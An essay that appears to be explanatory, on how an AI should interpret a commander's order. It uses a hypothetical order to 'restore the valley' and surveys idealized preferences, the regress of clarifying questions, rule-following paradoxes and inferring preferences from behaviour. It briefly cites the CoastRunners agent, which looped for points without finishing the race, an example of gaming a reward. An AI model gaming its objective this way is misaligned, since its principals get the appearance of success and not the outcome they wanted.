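# Asking a human commander which idealization of their wishes an AI should follow, and whether the questions can end

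## What is the AI asking when it asks how to read an order?

Before an AI can obey an order, it has to decide what following the order means. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human wishes or values, have several candidates. The AI could follow the words themselves, what the speaker had in mind, or what the speaker would want with better information or after more thought. These are often the same, but when they differ, the AI could ask the commander, the human whose orders it follows (many authors write "principal"), which one to use. However, the reply is also something a human has said, so the AI may have to interpret it too.

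### The valley

Suppose a commander called Ada tells a very capable AI to "restore the valley where I grew up". She left fifty years ago and has not been back. Since then, an electricity company has dammed the river, the lake behind the dam has covered the meadows she remembers, and a town of 2,000 people has grown up downstream, on land the river used to flood every spring. Bringing back the old valley would mean removing the dam and moving the town. The AI knows all this, but Ada doesn't.

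The AI could take Ada's words literally. To restore something is to return it to an earlier state, so the dam comes down and the 2,000 people move. Even this reading is incomplete, because Ada didn't say which year she meant. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls this alignment with instructions. He illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. His real-life example is an agent that was rewarded for a high score in the game CoastRunners and looped in circles, scoring well but never finishing the race. He reports that technical researchers largely agree that they do not want agents this literal.

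The AI could instead follow what Ada meant. She pictured a river, meadows and some replanting. Nobody in that picture lost a home, because it had not occurred to her that anyone lived there. An AI that kept to the picture as far as the facts allow would leave the dam and the town alone and replant the bare slopes above the lake. Gabriel calls this target expressed intentions and thinks it is demanding, since an AI may need to understand a good deal about culture and social practice to catch what a speaker leaves unsaid.

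Developers already ask something like this of their systems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out how its model Claude should behave. It tells Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want the content rewritten. It also tells Claude to look for standards that users hold but don't mention, such as keeping a program in the language they wrote it in. For Ada, "Don't evict anyone" is plausibly such a standard.

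Another possibility is what Ada would want if she were fully informed. Suppose part of the same meadow survives in the next valley and a developer is about to drain it. If Ada knew this and everything else relevant, she would lose interest in the slopes and have the AI buy the meadow. Gabriel calls these informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they were rational and had the relevant information.

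Knowing the facts is different from having thought about them for a long time. Suppose Ada has the same facts and ten years to think about them, and she comes to care about the river for its own sake. She would then want the dam down after all, but over forty years, with the AI buying each house only when its owner wanted to sell. Long reflection can change a person's ends, which Gabriel's informed preferences don't quite account for. They correct a person's information and reasoning about means, and he points out, following David Hume, that both are compatible with any ends.

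| Reading | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Ada's words | Takes down the dam, moves 2,000 people, replants the valley floor |
| What she meant | Leaves the dam and the town, replants the slopes above the lake |
| What she would want if fully informed | Leaves the valley as it is, buys the meadow next door |
| What she would want after long reflection | Takes down the dam over forty years, buying houses from willing sellers |

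The case is extreme. Someone who asks for a train timetable gets the same one under all four readings. But the acts in the table differ greatly, and doing some of them permanently rules out others.

Three of the six entries on Gabriel's own list are missing here. Revealed preferences, the ones a person's behaviour shows, help little with the valley, because behaviour is informative only about choices people have actually faced, and Ada has never had to choose between a meadow and a town. The other two, a person's objective interests and moral values, matter a great deal to what the AI should do. But an AI that refused to evict 2,000 people because eviction is wrong would be limiting its obedience, and how to limit obedience is a separate question from how to read an order.

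Recent work makes the choice among readings look harder. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered, across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and finds it unclear which layer an AI should treat as authoritative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so it is unclear what alignment with one person means once that person's preferences change or conflict across contexts. It proposes holding a general-purpose assistant to the ideal of a good assistant instead of matching preferences. That may well be right, but a good assistant to Ada would still have to decide what to do about the dam.

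### Improving on a person's wishes

The last two readings in the table depend on an *idealization procedure*, a rule that turns a person's actual wishes into the wishes they would have under improved conditions. Applied to Ada, it gives the wishes she would have after some specified change, such as learning more facts, having more time or calming down. Each way of specifying the change defines a different procedure. "Ten years of reflection" is one, and "ten years of reflection while living in the town" is another, which might well give a different result. The best-known proposal of this sort for AI, coherent extrapolated volition, would idealize the wishes of humanity as a whole.

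The most obvious reason to want such a procedure is that an order can be based on a factual error. Ada's order is based on the mistaken belief that the valley is more or less empty, and an AI that carries it out as if that were true gives her something she never wanted.

Weakness of will is another reason. Suppose Ada has resolved to spend no more than half her savings on the valley, but every evening, while looking at the old photographs, she tells the AI to spend a little more. If the AI follows each evening's wish, it acts on the impulse she is trying to resist. Gabriel cites addiction and severe hyperbolic discounting (giving far too much weight to immediate rewards) as reasons people prefer things that harm them.

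A person's own wishes can also conflict. Ada wants her valley back and wants nobody to lose a home, but given the facts, she can't have both. She may not yet have ranked these wishes, though a procedure that gave her time to think might lead her to do so. Finally, some people wish for too little. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen on people who have had little hope in life and have reconciled themselves to having little. An AI that takes their preferences at face value helps keep them in that position.

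The reason to distrust idealized preferences is that nobody can observe an idealized person. Gabriel writes that the AI has to apply "a corrective lens or filter" to the preferences it does observe, and somebody has to choose that lens. A bad choice attributes a stranger's wishes to Ada. Even with a good choice, if Ada does not care about the townspeople now, full information alone might not make her care.

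Anthropic's document warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. But it also says the acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are those a person "would endorse on reflection", which is a loosely specified idealization procedure.

### Putting the question to Ada

So the AI might ask her. Anthropic tells Claude to ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, tells the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). Neither company wants its AI to ask at every turn. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says an AI agent given an underspecified instruction should fill in details itself while carefully controlling side effects in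 the real world. Moving a town is a large side effect, so the valley seems a clear case for asking.

Asking is attractive partly because it is cautious and partly because it leaves the choice to Ada. Philosophers disagree about which idealized wishes, if any, have authority over actual ones, so an AI that chose for itself would impose an answer on Ada, and developers who chose in advance would impose one on every commander. If Ada chooses, whatever happens to the valley traces back to her choice, and the AI seems to remain an instrument.

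The AI should simply tell Ada about the dam, and telling commanders such facts would prevent many misreadings without any talk of idealization. But a very capable AI may know ten thousand facts that bear on the valley, and Ada has time for perhaps twenty, so something must determine which twenty it tells her and what it does about the rest. She also can't do ten years of reflection in one conversation. Gabriel adds that an AI working at superhuman speed may be unable to get continuous direction from anybody. Telling Ada more makes her better informed, but it doesn't settle how much further the AI should go on her behalf.

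The remaining question, the *procedural question*, is which idealization procedure, if any, the AI should apply to this order. It is about which version of Ada the AI should listen to, whereas an ordinary clarifying question, such as "which decade do you have in mind?", is about the valley. Her reply is a *procedural answer*. Here are four she might give.

Ada might tell the AI, "just do what I said". Taken literally, this picks the first row of the table, but people who say it are often complaining about being second-guessed and want the second row without the fuss. She may also be saying it before she has taken in what the literal order involves.

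The commander might not reply. Perhaps the message never reached her, or she thought it too silly to answer, or she has died. The AI then has to fall back on a *default*, a rule of interpretation that the commander did not choose and that applies when she has not settled the matter.

She might answer, "whatever I'd want if I had thought it through properly". With this thoughtful reply she seems to choose the bottom row, but she hasn't said what counts as "properly". Ada could think for a week or for ten years. She could do so alone in a cabin with her photographs, or in a rented room in the town with the 2,000 people for neighbours. She could hear the case for the river first, or the case for the town. Suppose the Ada in the cabin comes to want the dam gone, and the Ada in the rented room comes to want it left alone. Both have thought for ten years with the same facts, and the AI needs to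 know which of them thought *properly*.

The AI can't learn what Ada means by "properly" from facts about the valley. To call thinking proper is to approve of it as meeting some standard, and Ada hasn't said which standard. It might be the one she holds today, or the one she would hold after thinking the matter through properly, though that second definition uses the word again. Her answer rules out a snap judgement and probably a bribed or drugged one, but it gives the AI no way to choose among the remaining procedures. The obvious next step is to ask her what she meant.

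Or Ada might say, "You decide." The AI must then choose a reading without being told how. It could choose as it thinks best, or as it thinks Ada would have chosen if she had taken the trouble, and the two resulting readings may differ as much as any two rows of the table.

### Numbering the levels

A little notation keeps the levels apart. Call the order a₀. The AI's question about how to read a₀ is q₁, and Ada's procedural answer is a₁. If the AI needs to know how to read a₁, it asks q₂ and receives a₂. In general, for every n from 1 upwards:

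qₙ = the question of how to read aₙ₋₁

aₙ = the commander's reply to qₙ

Here a₀ is the order about the valley, a₁ is "whatever I'd want if I had thought it through properly", and in q₂ the AI asks what "properly" covers. Suppose a₂ is "the way I think when I'm calm and nobody is hurrying me". The AI can then ask, as q₃, whether it should take that description as Ada gave it or as she would give it if she knew how her calm moods affect her judgement.

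Only a₀ is about the valley. Each later answer is about the answer before it, so the AI has to work backward through them to decide how to act. It uses a₂ to interpret a₁, uses a₁ so interpreted to select an idealization procedure, and applies that procedure to a₀. A small difference in a later answer or its reading can therefore make a large difference to the act. For example, the dam comes down if calm, for Ada, means the cabin, but stays if it means the rented room. *The regress* is the series a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, in which each procedural answer raises a new question about how the AI should read or idealize it. A *stopping point* is anything that lets the AI act on one of these answers without asking the next question.

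## Why does the commander's answer need interpreting as well?

Suppose Ada has answered the procedural question, and the AI intends to do what she asked. It still has to find out what she asked. It may not know which rule her words express. Even if it understands her words, it may not know what she wants, because people's answers mix their wishes with their mistakes. Whether the AI should take her answer as given or idealize it in turn is a separate question.

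"Read it the way I meant it" looks like an answer that nobody could get wrong, so it makes a good test.

### Carroll's notebook

In 1895 the journal *Mind* published Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue about one step in a proof by Euclid. The Tortoise has Achilles write three sentences in a notebook:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

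(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them. Achilles therefore asks it to accept C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, provided Achilles writes C down too, but then asks why it must accept Z. Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write that down as D, and E follows. Months later the narrator finds Achilles still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

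Writing C in the notebook makes it another premise, although it was meant to be the rule that takes a reader from A and B to Z. The reader now has to infer Z from three premises instead of two, and adding D makes it four without closing the gap. Although C is true, accepting it or any further sentence is not the same as inferring Z, which the reader still has to do.

Ada's answer is in the same position as C. The AI records her order and, next to it, "read the order the way she meant it". It still has to work out from these two entries what to do. It could ask, "Given that you want me to read your order the way you meant it, should I now read it that way?" Ada would say yes, which would give the AI a third entry to interpret.

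Unlike the Tortoise, a working computer carries out an instruction without first looking up another instruction that tells it to. An AI that receives Ada's answer will likewise do something with it, because its developers trained it to respond to such answers. Carroll's story shows that no answer can apply itself, so something already in the AI has to apply it. The story doesn't show that the AI gets stuck. But the Tortoise understood C and merely declined to use it, so the AI is in a worse position if it can't tell what using Ada's answer would involve.

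### A rule that fits whatever the AI does

In section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein states a paradox: "no course of action could be determined by a rule" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*), because any action agrees with the rule on some interpretation. Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein centres on this paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) works through his example. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant *quaddition*, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that fits her past usage is 5, and her earlier sums can't settle which function she meant because they all fit both.

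The same can happen to "the way I meant it". Suppose the AI has worked for Ada for years, ordering groceries and booking trips, and she has always told it to read her orders the way she meant them. None of those orders affected more than 1,000 people. Everything she has said and approved therefore fits both the rule "do what I had in mind" and a bent rule, "do what I had in mind if the order affects at most 1,000 people, and otherwise follow my words to the letter". The valley order affects 2,000 people, so an AI following the bent rule would take her words literally and bring down the dam.

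Ada couldn't rule out the bent rule by replying that she makes no exceptions for large cases, because someone who follows that rule doesn't think of the literal reading as an exception. The rule has required that reading for large cases all along. Similarly, if someone tells Kripke's sceptic that she learned a general rule for adding, the sceptic asks what she meant by the words of that rule.

On the usual reading of the argument, even a very capable AI could not escape the problem by knowing Ada very well. The sceptic grants complete access to a person's behaviour and mind, and claims that nothing there makes it true that she meant addition. (Some philosophers, including Hannah Ginsborg, read the problem as one about knowledge instead.) Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". He was presenting the argument as it struck him, and according to the Stanford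 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorses neither the argument nor the solution he offers.

Many philosophers have tried to find the missing fact, and two of their attempts matter for the AI. On the first, a person means whatever she is disposed to say. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix her meaning, she means some odd function by "plus" and has answered correctly. Jared Warren (2020) tries to fix this by counting only dispositions that are stable in normal situations, when the speaker is clear-headed and not, for example, drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who reliably gives the sum might still mean some other function and be reliably wrong. Warren's clear-headed speaker is also already a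 slightly improved one, so an AI that used his test to find out what Ada meant would have picked an idealization procedure before reading which one she chose.

The other attempt is to prefer the more natural interpretation. David Lewis argued in 1983 that adding counts as going on in the same way and quadding doesn't, which makes addition the more eligible thing to mean. James Shaw gives a less metaphysical version in a 2023 book, discussed in a 2025 journal symposium, on which we mean the most regular and uniform continuation of our clearly good uses. Critics reply that people know what they mean without inferring it from the simplicity of hypotheses. That objection has force if the question is how Ada knows her own meaning, but much less if it is how the AI can know it, because the AI is an outsider and has to infer her meaning from something. "Do what I had in mind" is simpler than the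 bent rule, so an AI that preferred simple readings would get this case right. Simplicity therefore looks like a decent guide to what her words mean, though it turns out to be a poor guide to what she wants.

### Understanding without interpreting

Wittgenstein himself replies, also in section 201, that there must be a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation, and that it shows in how people follow the rule from case to case. The essay *The Paradox in PU § 201* identifies his target as the idea that an act of interpretation always comes between an expression and its use. John McDowell and Barry Stroud develop the same thought. If understanding a sentence always required a second sentence to interpret it, nobody would understand anything. People who have learned to use signposts, for example, go where they point without first interpreting them.

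Paul Boghossian (2012) doubts that this helps. He argues that to follow a rule, a person has to infer what it requires here and now, but inferring is itself a case of following a rule, so each act of rule-following would need another one first, much as in Carroll's problem. Alexander Miller replies that a trained person needs no such inference, because she has learned a practice of applying rules of that sort and can apply the rule directly. In a 2024 book he adds that this training works because the learners are human beings, whose shared nature makes it almost certain that they will go on to apply rules as their teachers do.

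This last part is a problem for the AI, which doesn't have a human nature. It has learned from a great deal of human writing and from human corrections, and in everyday cases it mostly goes on as people do. If Ada asks an assistant to keep a letter short, it needn't ask how many words count as short. But addition and quaddition also agree in everyday cases, so this agreement doesn't show how the AI will go on in unusual ones. When a child has done a few dozen sums, her teacher can expect her to go on normally, partly because human children do. That reason is weaker for an AI's developers, so they have to rely on tests, and it is hard to test how the AI interprets Ada when a town is at stake.

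Claudine Verheggen has a more hopeful view. She holds that to have a language, a speaker must have communicated with others about a shared world, but doesn't have to mean the same things by their words as a community does. By that standard, an AI that talks with Ada and learns from her corrections could be in a fairly good position, if it can have a language at all.

The bent rule may also make the AI's foreignness look more important than it is. A human helper from Ada's old village would correctly interpret "the way I meant it", but would be no better than the AI at interpreting "whatever I'd want if I had thought it through properly".

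People have long practice in interpreting each other's everyday requests, but almost none in working out what someone would want after ten years of reflection. Neither the helper nor the AI could have learned an established way to do this, so Wittgenstein's reply works much better for Ada's simple answers than for her thoughtful ones.

### Wishes and mistakes

Even if the AI understands every word Ada says, it still faces a version of the problem with Smith, who might mean addition and forget to carry, or might mean something else and get it right. Ada's answers likewise depend on both what she wants and any errors she makes in pursuing it, and the AI sees only the answers.

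Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give this a precise form. They consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what a person does and infers a *reward function*, a score for how good each action is in each situation by that person's lights. Write R for the reward function and π for the person's policy, meaning what she does in every situation. Between them stands a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality, biases and slips. A pair of planner and reward function fits the person if

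p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. So even knowing what a person does in every situation doesn't rule out any reward function.

To see how this affects the procedural question, suppose that every morning for a month the AI asks Ada how to read her order, and she says, "Work out what I'd want if I knew the facts." Every evening, while she looks at the old photographs, it asks again and she says, "Just do what I said." At least five explanations fit this pattern of answers.

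| What Ada wants | How she answers | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Idealizing, at all hours | Correctly in the morning, wrongly in the evening | Idealize the order |
| Her literal words, at all hours | Wrongly in the morning, correctly in the evening | Take down the dam |
| Idealizing in the morning, her words in the evening | Always correctly | Follow the answer for the hour |
| Her words in the morning, idealizing in the evening | Always wrongly | Reverse every answer |
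| Nothing in particular | Out of habit | Anything it likes |

Most people would say that the photographs distort her judgment. But it is also possible that she gives the responsible-sounding answer when she is fresh and the honest one when she is tired. Asking her on more mornings and evenings won't settle the matter, because every explanation will always predict the same answers. This makes the problem worse than a better-known one in the field, in which several reward functions fit the behavior of a person who acts optimally. In that case, watching the person in enough different environments can remove the ambiguities that matter.

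The usual remedy for too many hypotheses is to prefer the simplest, as it was for the bent rule. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any pair that fits Ada can generate her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The programs for the last three explanations in the table are hardly longer than that. For example, the program for "She wants to do whatever she does, and does it perfectly" is the program for her policy plus a short wrapper. These explanations are therefore among the simplest available, even though no sensible person believes them.

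Simplicity also does little to distinguish a reasonable explanation from its opposite. If we reverse all of Ada's wishes and also reverse how she pursues them, her behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few symbols. The first two explanations in the table are related in this way, so a preference for short programs gives the AI almost no reason to choose between idealizing Ada's order and taking down the dam.

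These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language, but Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could rig a language to make the right pair short. They argue, but don't prove, that the right pair is more complex than the silly ones, because human judgements about irrationality contain a lot of detail that behaviour alone doesn't supply. For example, to describe one known bias properly, one would have to know why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument seems plausible, and the problem of the mirror image doesn't depend on it.

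If the AI asks Ada which explanation is right, her answer is more behaviour that needs interpreting. Suppose she says, "Ignore me in the evenings, I get sentimental." That helps anyone who already trusts what she says about herself. But a full description of her policy includes what she would say to this question and to every later one, so someone who believes that she says responsible things when she is fresh will see this answer as another example. The AI needs a view about Ada's errors before it can learn her wishes from such an answer.

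Armstrong and Mindermann also give evidence that people judge their own rationality unreliably. The order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and most people fail to see some of their own biases. In an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants reversed their earlier judgement after hearing an argument about which choice was rational.

One could instead look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She might want his money and have estimated her chances from the cards, or she might want to flatter him by letting him beat her and have judged from his confident manner that he will win. Different steps would produce the same action, so someone who could read those steps might be able to tell which explanation is right. But they would have to know that a certain quantity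 in Alice's head stands for her chance of winning, and that again means interpreting signs, this time in a brain.

Despite the theorem, friends make such judgements about each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have derived from observation alone. An AI could have such assumptions too. Assuming that people are rational apart from random noise is too crude, because the AI would then mistake a repeated bias for a wish. Some researchers have modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. A 2019 proposal starts from noisy rationality and lets the model of the planner adapt to a person's systematic errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try. In each case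 the AI uses the assumptions to interpret Ada's answers, so they have to come from somewhere else.

### What Ada could have said instead

With an assumption of this kind in place, the AI can get more out of an answer than its literal content. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all human feedback as a choice from a set of options. The robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. It then assumes that she was more likely to choose an option the better the resulting behaviour is by her own lights:

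P(option | wishes) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

β measures how reliably she chooses. A large β means she almost always picks the best option, zero means she picks at random, and a negative β means she tends to pick badly. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so.

The same method applies to Ada's unclear word "properly". Suppose she says, "Whatever I'd want if I had thought it through properly", when she could have added "and had lived among the townspeople". The AI starts out thinking it equally likely that she wants it to model ten years in the cabin or ten years in the town. Give an answer the value 1 if it leads the AI to the procedure she wants and 0 if it doesn't. The short answer leaves the AI guessing, so its value is ½ either way. The longer answer is worth 1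 if she wants the town and 0 if she wants the cabin. With β = 4, the probability that she would give the short answer is exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(0)), or about 0.88, if she wants the cabin, and exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(4)), or about 0.12, if she wants the town. After hearing the short answer, the AI should be 88 per cent confident that she wants the cabin, without having to ask q₂.

The calculation is only as accurate as the value assumed for β. At β = 0 the AI learns nothing from the short answer and stays at 50 per cent. At β = −4 the figures swap, as they did in the table, and the AI becomes 88 per cent confident in the town. The calculation also depends on Ada having considered the longer answer. If she still doesn't know that the town exists, her silence about it is no evidence of what she wants. Jeon and colleagues note more generally that a robot may be wrong about a set of options it can't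 observe, and may then draw worse conclusions about what the person wants.

The *kind* of feedback a person chooses can also be evidence of what they want. Switching a robot off when they could have corrected its path is an example of this choice, called a meta-choice. The idea was tested with simulated people in a small grid world containing lava. When every available correction would have led through the lava, switching off was the sensible choice, and a robot that took this into account became more confident that lava was bad. When the person corrected the robot and left it running, the robot learned that reaching the goal mattered. In both set-ups, it learned more than a robot that considered only the feedback itself, and it performed better in new environments.

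Ada might make a meta-choice by answering the procedural question with a sketch of the valley, or by telling the AI to stop asking. If she deliberately chose that response over a fuller answer, the AI has learned something about how much further inquiry she wants, but she may just have been irritated. Jeon and colleagues simulated people who chose the type of feedback at random, and a robot that assumed those choices were deliberate formed badly distorted beliefs and did worse. They recommend dropping that assumption for people who choose poorly between types of feedback. To follow that advice, the AI has to judge how well Ada chooses, and so has to interpret her errors.

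### Does the series have to end?

So the AI can always ask another question about Ada's last answer, but this doesn't necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that regresses can be vicious for several reasons and that some are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two series with the same structure. Every natural number has a successor, which bothers hardly anyone, because there is no reason to expect the numbers to run out. If every event had an earlier event as its cause, there would be infinitely many past events, which is a problem if the past is finite.

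For the AI, the difference is between two claims about the series of answers:

*Possible:* for every n, the AI can ask qₙ₊₁, the question of how to read aₙ.

*Required:* for every n, the AI may use aₙ only once it has an answer to qₙ₊₁ that it may use.

If only the first claim is true, the series is like the numbers. The AI could ask more about what Ada meant by "calm", just as it could count higher, but it can stop. If the second is true, the AI can't use a₁ until it can use a₂, can't use a₂ until it can use a₃, and so on, so it never uses any of them. Ada's limited time is only part of the difficulty. Even if she answered the first question in a minute, the next in half a minute, the one after in a quarter, and so on, finishing infinitely many in two minutes, the AI would have to work backward from later answers to earlier ones, and there would be no last answer to start from.

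So the regress is vicious only if *Required* is true, and none of the arguments above establishes that. Achilles never reached his conclusion because he let the Tortoise insist on a written rule before every step. Kripke's sceptic shows that any answer has deviant readings, but their possibility alone is no reason to suspect one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the AI needs assumptions that Ada's behaviour doesn't supply, and the AI may have them before she speaks.

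*Required* would be hard to avoid for an AI that understood no human sentence without a further explanation, because it wouldn't understand the explanation either. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about a regress associated with the philosopher F. H. Bradley, which starts from the question of what it is for a thing to have a property. Each answer contains another statement of the same kind, so the answers can't help someone who finds all such statements mysterious. The regress is harmless, though, to someone who understands the statements and only wants to know what in the world makes them true. An AI that already understands most of what Ada says is more like this second person. It can treat a₂ as an ordinary sentence that removes one particular doubt about a₁.

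Developers could still build *Required* into an AI by accident, for example with the rule "ask whenever an instruction has more than one possible reading", because every reply has more than one possible reading. Anthropic's guidance that Claude should ask when an instruction is *genuinely* ambiguous avoids this, but it leaves Claude to judge which ambiguities are genuine.

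## Should the answer be taken as given, or idealized in turn?

Now suppose Ada answers that the AI should go by what she would want after ten years of thinking in the cabin, and the AI understands exactly what she means. It can work out that she would then want the dam gone, but it can still ask why her answer should decide what happens to the valley.

Every reason for idealizing Ada's order is also a reason for idealizing her answer. She may be mistaken about the cabin, thinking it would make her patient when it would make her bitter. She may have picked it out of weakness, because she suspects that a week among the townspeople would shake her resolve and she doesn't want to find out. She may be torn between a procedure that is fair to the town and one that gives her back the river. Or she may be asking for too little, since a commander who says "just do what I said" may have learned over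 a lifetime that nobody cares what she thinks on reflection. If such things justify correcting a₀, they seem to justify correcting a₁, and a₂ after it. But if the AI takes a₁ as given because Ada said it, it has the same reason to take a₀ as given, and it didn't need to ask her.

Ada's position as commander explains why the AI obeys her and not the electricity company. But it applies equally to everything she says, so it can't explain why one of her statements should govern another.

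The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined a closely related problem in metaethics, the study of what value judgements are about and what could make them true. On the view he discusses, a thing is valuable for a person if, and because, some idealized version of her would value it. The idealized person's attitudes make things valuable rather than detecting values that were there already, so nobody can test an idealization procedure by whether it finds the right values. If Ada's goals were stored in her head in a form the AI could read, it could skip the procedure. Carlsmith assumes that people have only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits, which the procedure has to make into something coherent. Brainwashing can also produce coherence, so something else has to distinguish the procedures that deserve trust. He looks for it outside the person's attitudes, then in the attitudes she actually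 has, and then in the attitudes she would have if idealized.

An obedient AI needn't accept this view of value, because it has to work out which version of Ada to obey, not what is good for her. But it has the same places to look for an answer.

### One procedure for everybody

If one idealization procedure were right for all commanders, whatever they thought of it, the AI could apply it without asking, and Ada's answer about the cabin would not matter. Carlsmith finds full information the most compelling candidate for such a procedure.

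In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what entitles people who think that desires create value to prefer informed desires to actual ones. He compares improving desires to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense for someone who wants to know the time because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If it did, a watch with a flat battery would be as accurate as any other. Similarly, improving Ada's wishes makes sense if there is an independent truth about what she should want, which her improved wishes would track better. Anyone who denies that there is such a truth seems to have no reason to improve them. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that informed desires give the right results, but he thinks a theory needs more support than that. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*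 (2009), Sobel sets out Enoch's challenge and tries to meet it. He points out that many defenders of informed desires have been openly proposing such a revision.

In his own reply, Sobel compares informing someone's desires to finding out which flavour of ice cream she likes best. The people testing her may have her cleanse her palate between spoonfuls, or change the order of the flavours, without any view about which flavour ought to win. They only want her to taste what is in front of her. Similarly, he argues, a desire that depends on ignorance is for the thing as the person falsely imagines it, whereas informed desires are "more genuinely for their object". By that standard, Ada's order was not really for the valley as it is.

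This is a good answer as far as it goes, although Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* responds to it. It also applies to Ada's procedural answer, which is another wish for something she may be imagining wrongly. She pictures the woman in the cabin as herself with more time. Before the AI obeys that woman, it should presumably tell Ada where the cabin and the rented room would each lead her. So if Sobel is right, the AI has a reason to idealize Ada's answer in turn, at least by making sure it is an informed one.

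Once Ada knows where each procedure leads, however, she may choose the one whose result she likes. She would then be using her unimproved wishes about the valley to pick the procedure that was meant to improve them. Carlsmith doesn't object to this, because he thinks a person can count it against a method of reflection if the method would make her give up something she cherishes. He may be right, but then the AI might as well have described the possible outcomes for the valley and asked her to choose one.

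Sobel's argument also covers less than people usually want from idealization. Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whose wishes seem to need correcting, and plain misinformation is to blame in only one, where a man dotes on a puppy that is really an unconscious robot made by aliens. The others include a man who can't bring himself to cut off his trapped hand to save his life, a woman whose preferences are circular, and a woman who wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Picturing the colleague's suffering accurately won't settle which of those two wishes she should keep.

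Even full information may not lead to a single set of wishes, since the Ada in the cabin and the Ada in the rented room had the same facts. Sobel himself argued in an earlier article that it is hard to see how anyone could accurately grasp all the lives open to her. Someone who has had many kisses, for example, cannot experience another as if it were her first. Carlsmith adds that a being with full information would need an enormous mind (he imagines a brain the size of a galaxy) and that the person it grew out of might be unable to understand its wishes. If Ada's enlarged self wanted to fill the valley with tiny mirrors and assured her that this was a bit like happiness, she could reasonably wonder whether it had discovered something valuable or gone mad.

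Once all the facts are known, somebody still has to decide how much weight to give calm, sympathy and consistency. Anyone who writes those weights into a universal procedure has made a value judgement on Ada's behalf.

### The procedure Ada favours

The AI might go by Ada's own views about procedures, using the cabin because she trusts it. An AI that asks her and takes the answer as given is doing this, so Carlsmith's three objections to relying on actual attitudes also apply to stopping at a₁.

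Ada may have no settled view about procedures. She trusts the cabin when she thinks about the river and the rented room when she thinks about fairness, and she means it both times. The AI could look for a procedure to resolve this conflict, but the conflict is about which procedure to trust. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best one. He suspects that people who expect an answer imagine everyone is already running a program for working out their values, which only needs time to finish. But the method a person would set up might depend on the weather, what she had for breakfast, or which books she read first. If the AI asks Ada which of those occasions best represents her, her answer may depend on the same kinds of things.

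Suppose, though, that she does have a settled view. Carlsmith's next objection is that it gets a priority nobody has explained. Ada has been homesick for the valley for fifty years. Her opinion that ten years of reflection should overrule her homesickness occurred to her on Tuesday, when the AI asked. Both are attitudes of hers, and the homesickness is much the older and stronger. It isn't obvious why the AI should use Tuesday's opinion to judge the homesickness and not the other way round. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about consistency. Somebody who wants to be consistent may have to drop several things she cares about, and he asks why the wish for consistency should be able to eliminate the others when it could be one wish among many. (He thinks consistency may have a better claim than this suggests, but doesn't argue for it.)

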